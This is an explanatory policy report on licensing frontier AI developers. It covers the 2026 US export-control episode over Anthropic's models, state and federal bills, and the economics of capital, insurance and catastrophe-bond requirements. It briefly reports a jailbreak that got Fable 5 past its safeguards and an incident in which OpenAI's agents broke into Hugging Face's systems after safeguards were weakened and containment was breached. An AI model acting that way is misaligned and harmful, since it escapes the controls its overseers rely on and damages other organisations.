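# Licensing frontier AI developers: financial requirements and firm size

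## What is a licence with a financial requirement, and does any AI developer need one today?

A licence is permission that a firm must get from an authority before it carries on an activity, and that the authority can refuse or later withdraw. Banks, stockbrokers, insurers and operators of nuclear power plants all need licences. In finance, many licences carry a financial requirement, which is a duty on the firm to show that money is available. Since 2023, some legislators, researchers and AI companies have proposed licences for the firms that build the most capable AI models, and at least one recent proposal includes a financial requirement. No developer in the United States needed such a licence in December 2026. For eighteen days in June 2026, however, one developer needed the government's permission to let foreign nationals use two of its models, and people still disagree about what to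 call the arrangement that followed.

A financial requirement can take four forms. A capital requirement means the firm must keep a set amount of its own money in forms it can quickly turn into cash. A net-worth requirement means the value of everything the firm owns, including offices and patents, must exceed its debts and other liabilities by a set amount. A surety bond is a third party's promise to pay claims, up to a fixed sum, if the licensed firm does not. Under an insurance requirement, the firm pays a premium to an insurer, which covers specified kinds of loss up to a limit. A licence fee does not count as a financial requirement here, because the authority spends it on supervision, leaving nothing to pay claims.

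People often use "licensing" loosely for arrangements in which no authority can refuse permission. Registration requires a firm to tell an authority who it is and what it does, but the firm can go ahead without approval. Under liability rules, a developer can release a model without permission, but a court may order it to pay if someone suffers harm. In a voluntary review, the developer shows its model to an authority before release, but no law requires it to do so or to wait for an answer. The usual reason for wanting more than liability, which Smith (2024) gives in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, is that some advanced systems could cause harm so severe that rules which apply only afterwards come too late. Smith's own description mixes the terms, since he has developers "register" with a body that then sets conditions on how they train and deploy their models. The body's power to withhold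 permission would make this a licence.

Frontier developers train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Legislators have mostly defined that limit by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations computers perform while a model learns from its data. Illinois sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would take about 116 days to perform that many. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

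### From Senate testimony to a voluntary framework

Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. Later that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for AI legislation that included licensing for advanced models. Neither proposal became law, and by 2026 political opinion had turned against licensing.

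*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, finds that the heaviest state bills failed, while those that resemble what the companies already do became law. In California, for example, S.B. 1047 would have placed duties on developers, on the firms that supply them with computing power and on auditors, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed S.B. 53, a much lighter bill by the same senator, which chiefly requires developers to disclose how they guard against catastrophic harm. All nine frameworks that the paper compares have developers adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks of their models and take steps to reduce them, but they do not share a requirement to get permission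 to operate.

The Trump administration set out to remove rules, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by calling for an end to "red tape and onerous regulation". Then, in April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems without human help. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require such models to go through a process and be proven safe before public release. That requirement would have been close to a licence, but the order issued in June was voluntary.

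### The June order and the export controls

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies sixty days to create a classified procedure for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which the director of the NSA would designate a model a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they were to create a framework under which a developer could ask whether its model met the designation, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Under paragraph (c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new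 AI models.

In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomed the rejection of formal licensing but saw hints of a growing government role in identifying frontier models and selecting trusted partners. The disclaimer applies only to how section 3 is read, and section 5 of the order preserves the powers that agencies already hold by law. Those powers include export control, which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

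Anthropic released two new models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June the government directed the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

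Anthropic complied with the directive and objected to it on the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood this evidence to be a narrow "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it would point out flaws in a piece of software. The company argued that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that applying this standard to everyone would in effect halt every new release. It did want the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

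Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found the technique. When Anthropic tried the reported tasks on older and weaker models, many of them identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but others can check it because several of the models named belong to competitors. The company nonetheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also refuses more harmless requests from programmers.

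Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, in a letter reported by Fortune (2026), he allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not meet its commitments.

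The government treated OpenAI similarly, but less strictly. On 26 June OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, having told the government who was taking part. It said the government had asked for the limit. Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the process was not quite what the company considered optimal. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

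*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues from these events that the voluntary framework is voluntary in name only. It concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together do, because the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public may have it, and every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, so outsiders cannot check how it makes these decisions. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that an administration could secretly misuse the same power, for instance by giving one political party's committee early access to a model before an election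 and denying it to the other. It asks Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

The label fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement that "a license is no longer required" to export either model or transfer it within the country. Anthropic therefore literally needed a licence for eighteen days, although it was an export licence for two named models already on sale, and the government published no criteria for granting it. OpenAI went along with a request. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had Anthropic's treatment in mind, and the timing makes that plausible, but OpenAI also had a contract with the Defense Department and other reasons to stay on good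 terms. As far as anyone has reported, neither case involved a financial requirement. The conditions Sobhan lists all concern conduct, and none would help a victim collect damages.

By December the episode had produced no permanent rule. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that the government lifted both restrictions within weeks through informal negotiations. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who find this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes. Developers could not look up in federal law what they must do to release a model.

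### What New York and Illinois require

State law does contain written duties that apply before a developer acts. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is the closest to a licence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the amendments that finalised it on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the filing duty as it stood in the amendment before Hochul signed it. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the New York Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement must include the company's identity, its contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, the names of its owners. Although the company must file before it operates, the duty is still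 registration in substance, because the company supplies facts about itself and the published summaries mention no stage at which the department evaluates them and grants or denies permission.

A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will make the rules under the RAISE Act, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department supervises banks and insurers, and it is used to asking firms how much capital they hold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority broad, but IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* specifies that the office may adopt rules as needed to implement the Act's provisions. The summaries mention no provision concerning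 a developer's finances. If the Act contains none, the office would probably need new legislation before it could demand capital or a bond.

Large frontier developers in New York will each pay a pro rata assessment to cover the department's costs of administering the disclosure duty. This is a fee rather than a financial requirement, because a person harmed by a model could not claim against it.

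Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2027, developers must file annual disclosure statements covering their corporate identity, ownership, points of contact and fees. The National Law Review gives no figure for the fees. Most of the other duties begin a year later, including an annual audit by an independent third party, which no other state had required. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private citizens cannot sue under the Act. Illinois does not appear to require developers to prove, before any breach, that they could pay these penalties. There is little doubt that a company with more than $500 million in revenue could pay them. It might not be able to cover the damage from the kind of event these laws exist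 to prevent, since the American bills that CSIS compares define a catastrophe as, among other things, more than $1 billion in damage.

### Bills in Congress, and the sums they leave out

Several federal bills would create a power to stop a model, and some would create licences, though not for developers. The earliest of the 2026 proposals was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would require licences for auditors but not for developers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large developers would have to hire licensed independent auditors every six months, and that firms that fail to comply would face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

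The same two representatives introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would license the organisations that assess AI companies, and the audits and assessments would vary with a company's revenue and resources. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". A developer could therefore start without permission, and the government could intervene later. The AI Kill Switch Act, also from July, is similar. It would require developers to keep the technical means of shutting a model down and allow the Department of Homeland Security to order them to use it.

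In September, Senate negotiators were discussing another bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty of care for AI firms (a liability rule), a power to block unsafe models, and a clause that would override state AI laws. Anthropic's own draft, which its representatives took to Congress in October, has a narrower power to block models. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and that only a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, would justify a suspension. Independent evaluators would register with the department.

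None of these accounts mentions an amount of capital, a bond or minimum insurance that a developer would have to show. WLRN reports no such requirement in the other measures it surveys, which range from guidelines on tracking AI agents to a permanent ban on "superintelligence". But news summaries leave out clauses, and the states have introduced hundreds of AI bills in recent years, so a forgotten bill may contain a figure that has not entered the public debate.

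Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections, which may reopen the matter. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte. The reported changes would leave stricter state laws in force, widen incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. None of them would introduce a licence for developers. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to go further and set up a new expert agency, while others favour an industry-funded regulator modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

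The clearest public demand for both a licence and a financial requirement came in an October 2026 essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The essay responded to Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, which could raise more than $100 billion at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to press reports. The draft prospectus reportedly warns investors that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. The essayist wants Anthropic, OpenAI and other frontier developers to delay any public offering until Congress has enacted licensing, independent safety evaluation, liability and "financial backstops".

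The essayist's argument starts from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The essayist holds that the state grants this privilege on the premise that insurance, regulation or some form of compensation will cover the harm a company may do to outsiders. Chemical plants are covered by liability insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds, all of which presuppose that money can make good the damage afterwards. Because money cannot make good a catastrophe, the essayist concludes that only control in advance will work, as Congress decided in 1954 when it opened nuclear power to private firms under federal licence. Selling shares before such control is in place would make it harder to impose. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable, and millions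 of new shareholders would have their own reasons to oppose a pause.

The statute that the Common Dreams essay proposes would require a frontier developer to hold a federal licence before offering shares to the public. Companies that are already public, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, would need one for their frontier work. The licence would require evaluation before deployment, an authority to pause training that no supply contract could override, and insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms". On this wording, a developer that stayed private might need no licence, which is an odd gap in a measure against catastrophe. The essay gives no amount for the insurance or funds and no method for deciding which harms are plausible. The financial requirement also conflicts with the claim that nobody can pay for a catastrophe, because a fund can't be scaled to a loss that nobody can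 pay. It makes more sense for smaller disasters, such as an AI agent disabling a hospital's computers, where victims could recover their losses if the developer or a backer had the money.

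## What is the money meant to achieve, and in what form could it be held?

How much insurance and funding developers would need under the Common Dreams essay's proposal depends on what the money is for. Money behind a licence can serve four purposes. It can pay the people a developer harms. It can encourage the developer to take care by giving it more to lose. It can fund an orderly shutdown, so that a developer that runs out of cash still has staff to guard its models and help customers move elsewhere. It can also screen out firms with nothing to lose, whose owners would keep the profits from a risky model and leave most of the damage to others.

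A sum that suits one purpose can be far too large or too small for another. Paying every victim in full takes as much money as the harm costs, but a firm may take proper care with much less at stake. The cost of a shutdown does not depend on the harm. For illustration, a developer that needed six months to close safely, and spent $5 million a month on security, storage and support, would need $30 million. It would also need access to that money just as it was failing. A liability policy would not provide this, because it pays only for claims against the firm.

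### Why a firm with few assets takes too little care

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for harm for which a court holds it liable. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard analysis. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability just like one that brings $30,000, because they lose everything either way. As a result, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, even when it would be better not to build it. If it does build the plant, it may also spend too little on safety.

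The following numbers illustrate the effect and are not estimates of AI risk. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm to outsiders, and a precaution costing $2 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. The precaution would reduce expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its chance) from $10 million a year to $5 million, so it is worth its cost to society. But a developer with $50 million in assets can lose only $50 million. It would spend $2 million a year to reduce its own expected payment from $0.5 million to $0.25 million. Liability alone would give the developer a financial reason to take the precaution only if it had more than $400 million in assets, because half a percent of $400 million is $2 million.

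The best level of care for society is the *x* that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care and *h* is the harm. A firm with assets *y* instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) · min(*y*, *h*). When *y* is smaller than *h*, each dollar spent on care saves the firm less than it saves society as a whole.

The same firm has too little reason to stay out of the business. Without the precaution, it expects to pay $0.5 million a year for harm, so it will go ahead with any model that earns more than that, even though the public expects to lose $10 million. Even a careful developer costs society $7 million a year, with $2 million spent on the precaution and $5 million in remaining expected harm, so it should operate only if its work is worth more than that.

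These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law demands. Shavell showed that firms need fewer assets to have an incentive to take due care under negligence, because doing so frees them from liability altogether. If courts treated the $2 million precaution as due care, the developer would save its whole expected payment of 1% of its assets, so the precaution would be worth buying if it had at least $200 million in assets. This works only if the courts and the developer know what counts as due care, which nobody has settled for frontier models.

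### What a minimum level of assets does

One remedy is to set a minimum level of assets that every licensed firm must hold. Shavell (2005) modelled this requirement in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* and found that it keeps out the parties who would take the least care, so those who remain are more careful on average. In his model, the requirement does not change the behaviour of firms that already hold more than the minimum. It makes a particular firm more careful only if the owners put in more money to meet it. If the owners of the $50 million developer added $350 million, the precaution would become worth paying for to them.

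But a floor also excludes firms that ought to operate. Suppose the $50 million developer's work is worth $15 million a year. The firm skips the precaution and causes $10 million of expected harm, but society is still $5 million a year better off with it. A $400 million floor would exclude it. Shavell (1986) uses the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring the owner to have $2 million excludes people who would willingly pay the $100,000.

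The best asset floor in Shavell's model is always lower than the possible harm, because firms whose assets fall just short of the harm already take almost as much care as they should. Letting them in is almost as safe as letting in firms that could pay for the full harm, and some of them do valuable work. The best floor may even be zero, because a floor is worth having only if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm from a firm that takes no care, which is $10 million a year in the example.

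It is hard to say whether frontier AI meets that condition. A successful developer may well produce more than $10 million of value a year, which would be a reason not to set any floor. But if the 1% chance were of causing $100 billion in harm, the expected harm would be $1 billion a year, and few small developers could produce that much value. People who disagree about a floor may therefore agree on the economics and differ only about the size and likelihood of the harm.

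Shavell notes that the best floor is higher where firms can raise capital, because it then excludes fewer worthwhile ones. Firms can also shield assets, for instance by putting a risky project into a thinly funded subsidiary, so an authority would have to check that the money stays where victims can claim it. Shavell's model assumes that care lowers the chance of an accident. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assumed instead that care limits the damage, and found that a complete ban on judgment-proof parties could then be the best policy. AI developers take both kinds of care, testing a model before release to make an accident less likely and keeping the means to shut it down to limit the damage.

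### When compulsory insurance does better

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. In the example, $1 billion of cover would cost the $50 million developer at least $10 million a year if it did not take the precaution, and 95% of that would pay for losses it would never have borne itself. The firms that most need insurance will therefore tend not to buy it unless the law requires them to.

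Suppose the law requires insurance, and the insurer can tell whether the developer takes the precaution. A fair premium is $10 million without it and $5 million with it, so the developer, like society, saves $5 million by spending $2 million. The developer also bears the full $7 million yearly cost of its activity, so it will carry on only if its work is worth that much. It needs only enough money for the premium and the precaution, whereas a floor would require $400 million. Shavell proved that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement always beats the best floor. Some people could not afford the premium, but a firm may be able to borrow against its future earnings to pay it.

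If the insurer cannot tell whether the developer has taken the precaution, it charges $10 million either way, and the developer has no reason to spend the $2 million. Economists call this tendency to take less care when someone else will pay moral hazard. Requiring insurance can then make a disaster more likely. A developer with $500 million in assets and no insurance would take the precaution because it would save $2.5 million in expected losses. If it were fully insured, it would stop, and the yearly chance of disaster would rise from 0.5% to 1%. A floor may work better in such a case. The premium would still discourage developers whose work is worth less than the harm they are likely to do, so the choice depends on whether carelessness or the entry of such developers is the bigger problem.

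Lawmakers can avoid some of this damage by having the insurance pay only after the developer's own assets run out. The $500 million developer would then buy cover for roughly the other half of the harm. It would lose everything it owned in a disaster, so it would still take the precaution. The $50 million developer would not take the precaution, because it would have even less to lose after paying the premium.

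Much therefore depends on what an insurer can verify. In his 1986 paper, Shavell expected insurers to do well when the precaution is a safety device they can verify cheaply, and badly when it is behaviour, such as how well a utility trains its reactor operators. An insurer could probably confirm that an AI company secures its models and logs what its agents do. Judging whether staff looked hard enough for dangerous behaviour before a release would be much harder.

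Shavell also doubted that financial requirements make sense when the victims are the firm's own customers. Customers who understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, which already gives the seller a reason to improve it. He did not think compensating victims was the best argument for such requirements, though he suspected it was the most common one. He cited a 2002 survey of the American liability system in which victims received 42% of what defendants paid and lawyers took much of the rest.

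### Four ways to hold the money

Capital, surety bonds, insurance and catastrophe bonds can all back a developer with the same sum, but they differ in who bears the loss and who has a reason to monitor the developer.

| Form | Who bears the loss | Who monitors the developer | Cost to a small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | The owners | The owners; the authority checks only the amount | The whole sum in advance |
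| Surety bond | The firm if it can repay the surety, otherwise the surety | The surety, mainly for ability to repay | A yearly fee, and often collateral |
| Liability insurance | The insurer, up to the policy limit | The insurer, as far as it can observe care | A yearly premium |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | An independent assessor, if the price depends on its rating | A yearly payment several times the expected loss, plus the cost of setting up the bond |

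Capital leaves the owners with the most to lose, and it is the only one of the four forms that a failing firm can spend on its own shutdown. It is also the hardest for a small firm to raise. A firm normally has to repay its surety for any claim the surety pays, so a surety bond is less of a saving than it appears. A surety asked to guarantee $400 million for a developer with $50 million would probably want collateral for much of the difference, and a firm that could supply that collateral would have little need for the bond. Insurance lets a small firm back its obligations with far more money than it has, if an insurer will sell it a policy.

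Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. The AI Frontiers essay *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (January 2026) proposes them for AI and suggests that regulators could make a minimum amount of this cover a condition of a licence. The developer would set up a separate company to sell the bonds and hold the investors' money in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay the investors a "coupon", much like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe happened, the separate company would pay out some or all of the money, and the investors would lose that amount. The money would be set aside in advance, whereas an insurer might be unable to pay after a great disaster.

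Because bond investors do not inspect a developer's safeguards, the proposal ties part of each developer's coupon to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices that does not yet exist. What should trigger a payout is also unclear. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to resources above a set level, would be quick, but the event might not coincide with real harm. The essay suggests setting the money aside when a specified technical failure occurs and paying it out once a court confirms liability.

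AI Frontiers estimates how much cover such a market could provide at first. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want an extra return of four to six times that because nobody knows the true risk, which would make the coupon 10% to 14%. If Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each paid about $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of collateral. The essay describes this as a starting point and estimates that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

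The estimate is based on what developers might be willing to pay, not on the harm they might cause. It is also sensitive to the 2%, which is a guess. If investors expected to lose 4% and wanted the same multiple, $50 million would support only about $180 million to $250 million. They might ask for even more, because an AI disaster would probably also bring down technology shares, whereas a hurricane does not affect most of an investor's other holdings. Even $500 million, shared among five developers, would pay for only half of a $1 billion catastrophe.

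The $10 million payment would mean little to Google but would exceed the yearly revenue of Imbue, a small AI start-up. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts that revenue below $10 million.

### Would insurers make frontier AI safer?

Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the fullest recent argument for compulsory insurance in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Weil objects to the licensed assessors in plans such as the FRONTIER Act because developers would typically choose and pay them. Weil expects this to reward leniency, as it did among credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer has to pay the claims if it is lenient with a client, but loses the client if it charges too much. It also has reason to keep monitoring the client while the policy runs, and it can require the client to fix problems to stay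 covered.

Weil draws on the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who needed tests of electrical equipment they could trust. Under his plan, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, without having to judge which models were safe. Policies would last a year and cover the developer as a whole. The insurer would reassess the developer after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. The insurer would charge more when a risk was unclear, which would encourage developers to make their systems easier to evaluate.

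Weil thinks the system is working as intended if a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford its premium. That is right when the premium reflects the developer's own risk. But insurers might also charge a small developer more simply because it is new and has little evidence to show them, and a careful firm could then lose its licence.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that he says did not fund the research, argues more cautiously that insurance reduces harm only if insurers prevent more losses than moral hazard creates. For that to happen, developers must be likely to take too little care without insurance, and insurers must be able and willing to correct this. He reports that research on environmental liability has found that judgment-proof firms behave much as the theory predicts, and he cites a 2019 study of drilling by Judson Boomhower as evidence that compulsory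 insurance can help.

Judgment-proofness turned out to matter less for frontier AI than Trout had expected. He asked which developers could survive a sudden claim of $20 billion, about the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, while many start-ups plausibly could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI. The leading companies have grown enormously since then. Trout used a valuation of about $60 billion for Anthropic, and the press has reported a valuation of nearly $2 trillion for its planned share sale. A valuation is not cash, though, and it could collapse after a disaster, just when victims needed the money. Still, a financial requirement meant to address judgment-proofness would mostly change the behaviour of smaller developers.

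Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. He thinks three other things do more to reduce care: the race for market share, overconfidence, and the fact that competitors benefit from safety research they did not pay for. An insurer could push against these pressures, but he doubts the ordinary market would produce one that did. He would have the law require cover only for catastrophes, which ordinary policies largely exclude, and encourage a single specialised insurer for the few leading developers. Ideally this would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. He would forbid "pure captives", insurers that are owned by a developer and cover only that developer, because no outsider would have money at risk.

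Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect insurers to do little for AI safety, because of what happened in cyber insurance. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers lacked data. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 caught insurers unprepared and led them to double or triple many premiums. Insurers assessed customers with long questionnaires that missed how well safeguards worked, but closer inspection might have sent customers to a competitor. Most premiums came to depend on a company's revenue or industry, so better security earned little or no discount. Insurers also lacked good evidence about which safeguards worked. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes kept the findings off the record, in case those findings came up in court.

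Weil cites cyber insurance to show that insurers can cover a new risk before they have much data on it, while Schwarcz and Wolff cite it to show that insurers can do so for two decades without reducing the risk. Both can be true, but a licensing authority that wants developers to take more care should give more weight to the second finding. An insurer that sets premiums by revenue charges $10 million whether or not the developer spends the $2 million on precautions, which is the bad case in Shavell's analysis.

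Inspections are more practical for frontier AI than for cyber insurance because there are only a handful of leading developers, each large enough to justify a team of inspectors. A licence could also require developers to let the inspectors in, and they could not leave Trout's single insurer for a competitor. However, the insurer would still need to learn which safeguards prevent a catastrophe, and very rare events provide little data. Insurance is therefore most likely to help with precautions that an inspector can check and that clearly limit ordinary losses, such as protecting models from theft.

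Developers may also be unable to buy the cover at all. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report in The Information that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Specialist insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, far below Trout's $20 billion. Anthropic has agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds. Insurers often cannot see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. They also fear that the failure of one widely used model could bring thousands of claims at once.

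If a licence required $1 billion of insurance today, even OpenAI might therefore be unable to buy it. A rich developer could hold capital instead if the rules allowed it, but a small one would have to stop. Under the more flexible rule in Shavell's model, a firm can meet the requirement with its own assets, insurance or a mixture of the two. He found this rule in most of the statutes he examined.

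Any of these forms will make developers more careful only if victims can collect damages. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that premiums stop reflecting risk if gaps in the law, legal immunities or weak enforcement protect developers from claims. In the worked example, if victims won only half the time, the developer would need $800 million in assets before the precaution paid for itself. If they won less than 40% of the time, the precaution would save the developer less than the $2 million it cost, however much capital or insurance it had.

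### Harms that no insurer can pay for

COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by the estimate that Weil uses, and he thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, according to Trout. Suppose a precaution cut the yearly chance of a $16 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points. Society would save $1.6 billion a year in expected harm. An insurer that could pay out at most $20 billion would itself be judgment-proof, so the precaution would save it only $2 million a year, and it would have no reason to offer the developer a larger discount than that.

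Weil concedes this and confines his case to the "insurable layer", the harms that private capital can pay for. For the rest, he would require insurers to publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight. He would also have courts award punitive damages after near misses. He mentions spreading the cost of a catastrophe among all developers, as American nuclear operators do.

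He also argues that largely the same precautions guard against ordinary and extreme losses. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The failures involved weakened safeguards and breached containment, which he also expects in the gravest scenarios. The overlap is plausible for containment and security, but it does not determine how much a developer will spend. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year, prevents $5 million of ordinary losses and makes an extreme disaster much less likely would earn a discount of little more than $5 million. An authority would have to require the safeguard directly to get it built. Shavell thought such rules could work where liability fails, because a firm must comply before it may act, but only to the extent that the authority knows what to require.

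## What would the licence allow a developer to do?

A licensing law has to specify which acts need permission. A frontier developer buys or rents computing power, trains a model, uses it inside the company and then usually releases it, either to everyone or to selected customers. A legislature could require a licence at any of these steps. The table shows who would check the licence at each step, and what an unlicensed firm could still do if only that step required one.

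| Step that needs a licence | Who would check | What an unlicensed firm could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Buying or renting large amounts of computing power | The chip seller or cloud provider | Rent smaller amounts, or use chips it already owns |
| Starting a large training run | The regulator | Train smaller models, or adapt models that others have published |
| Using a model inside the company | The regulator, through inspections and reports from staff | Train a model, or buy access to another firm's |
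| Releasing a model to the public | The regulator | Use the model internally and sell what it produces |
| Publishing a model's weights | The regulator, and perhaps the site that hosts the weights | Sell access to the model and keep the weights private |
| Offering dangerous functions to selected customers | The regulator for the developer, and the developer for its customers | Sell a version with those functions blocked |

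*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares a licence to release a model with a licence to develop one. A release licence would work much like drug approval, in that a company could develop what it liked but sell it only after it had passed the required tests. The 24 authors, some of whom worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, thought a release licence might not be enough, because a thief could steal a model or an employee could leak it before its release. Companies also use models internally and try them out on a small scale before releasing them, and a developer may never release a model widely if it prefers to sell what the model produces.

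The authors therefore suggested that a development licence might be a useful addition. A developer would have to protect its models from theft, for example, and assess the risks before each new training run. The United States already has controls this early in other fields. Anyone who wants to test an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

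In 2023 the authors recommended licensing only for the riskiest AI activities, and thought it could be too burdensome for the models of the time. In a summary of the white paper, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether licensing was yet justified or feasible. Some of the authors may think differently now that models can do much more.

### Computing power

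*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes separate licences for computing power, training and applications. The brief is by ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. It is undated but cites an agreement from the 2024 Seoul summit. Cloud providers and data centres operating above 10^17 operations a second would need the compute licence. They would have to track their hardware and carry out know-your-customer checks, which banks use to verify clients' identities.

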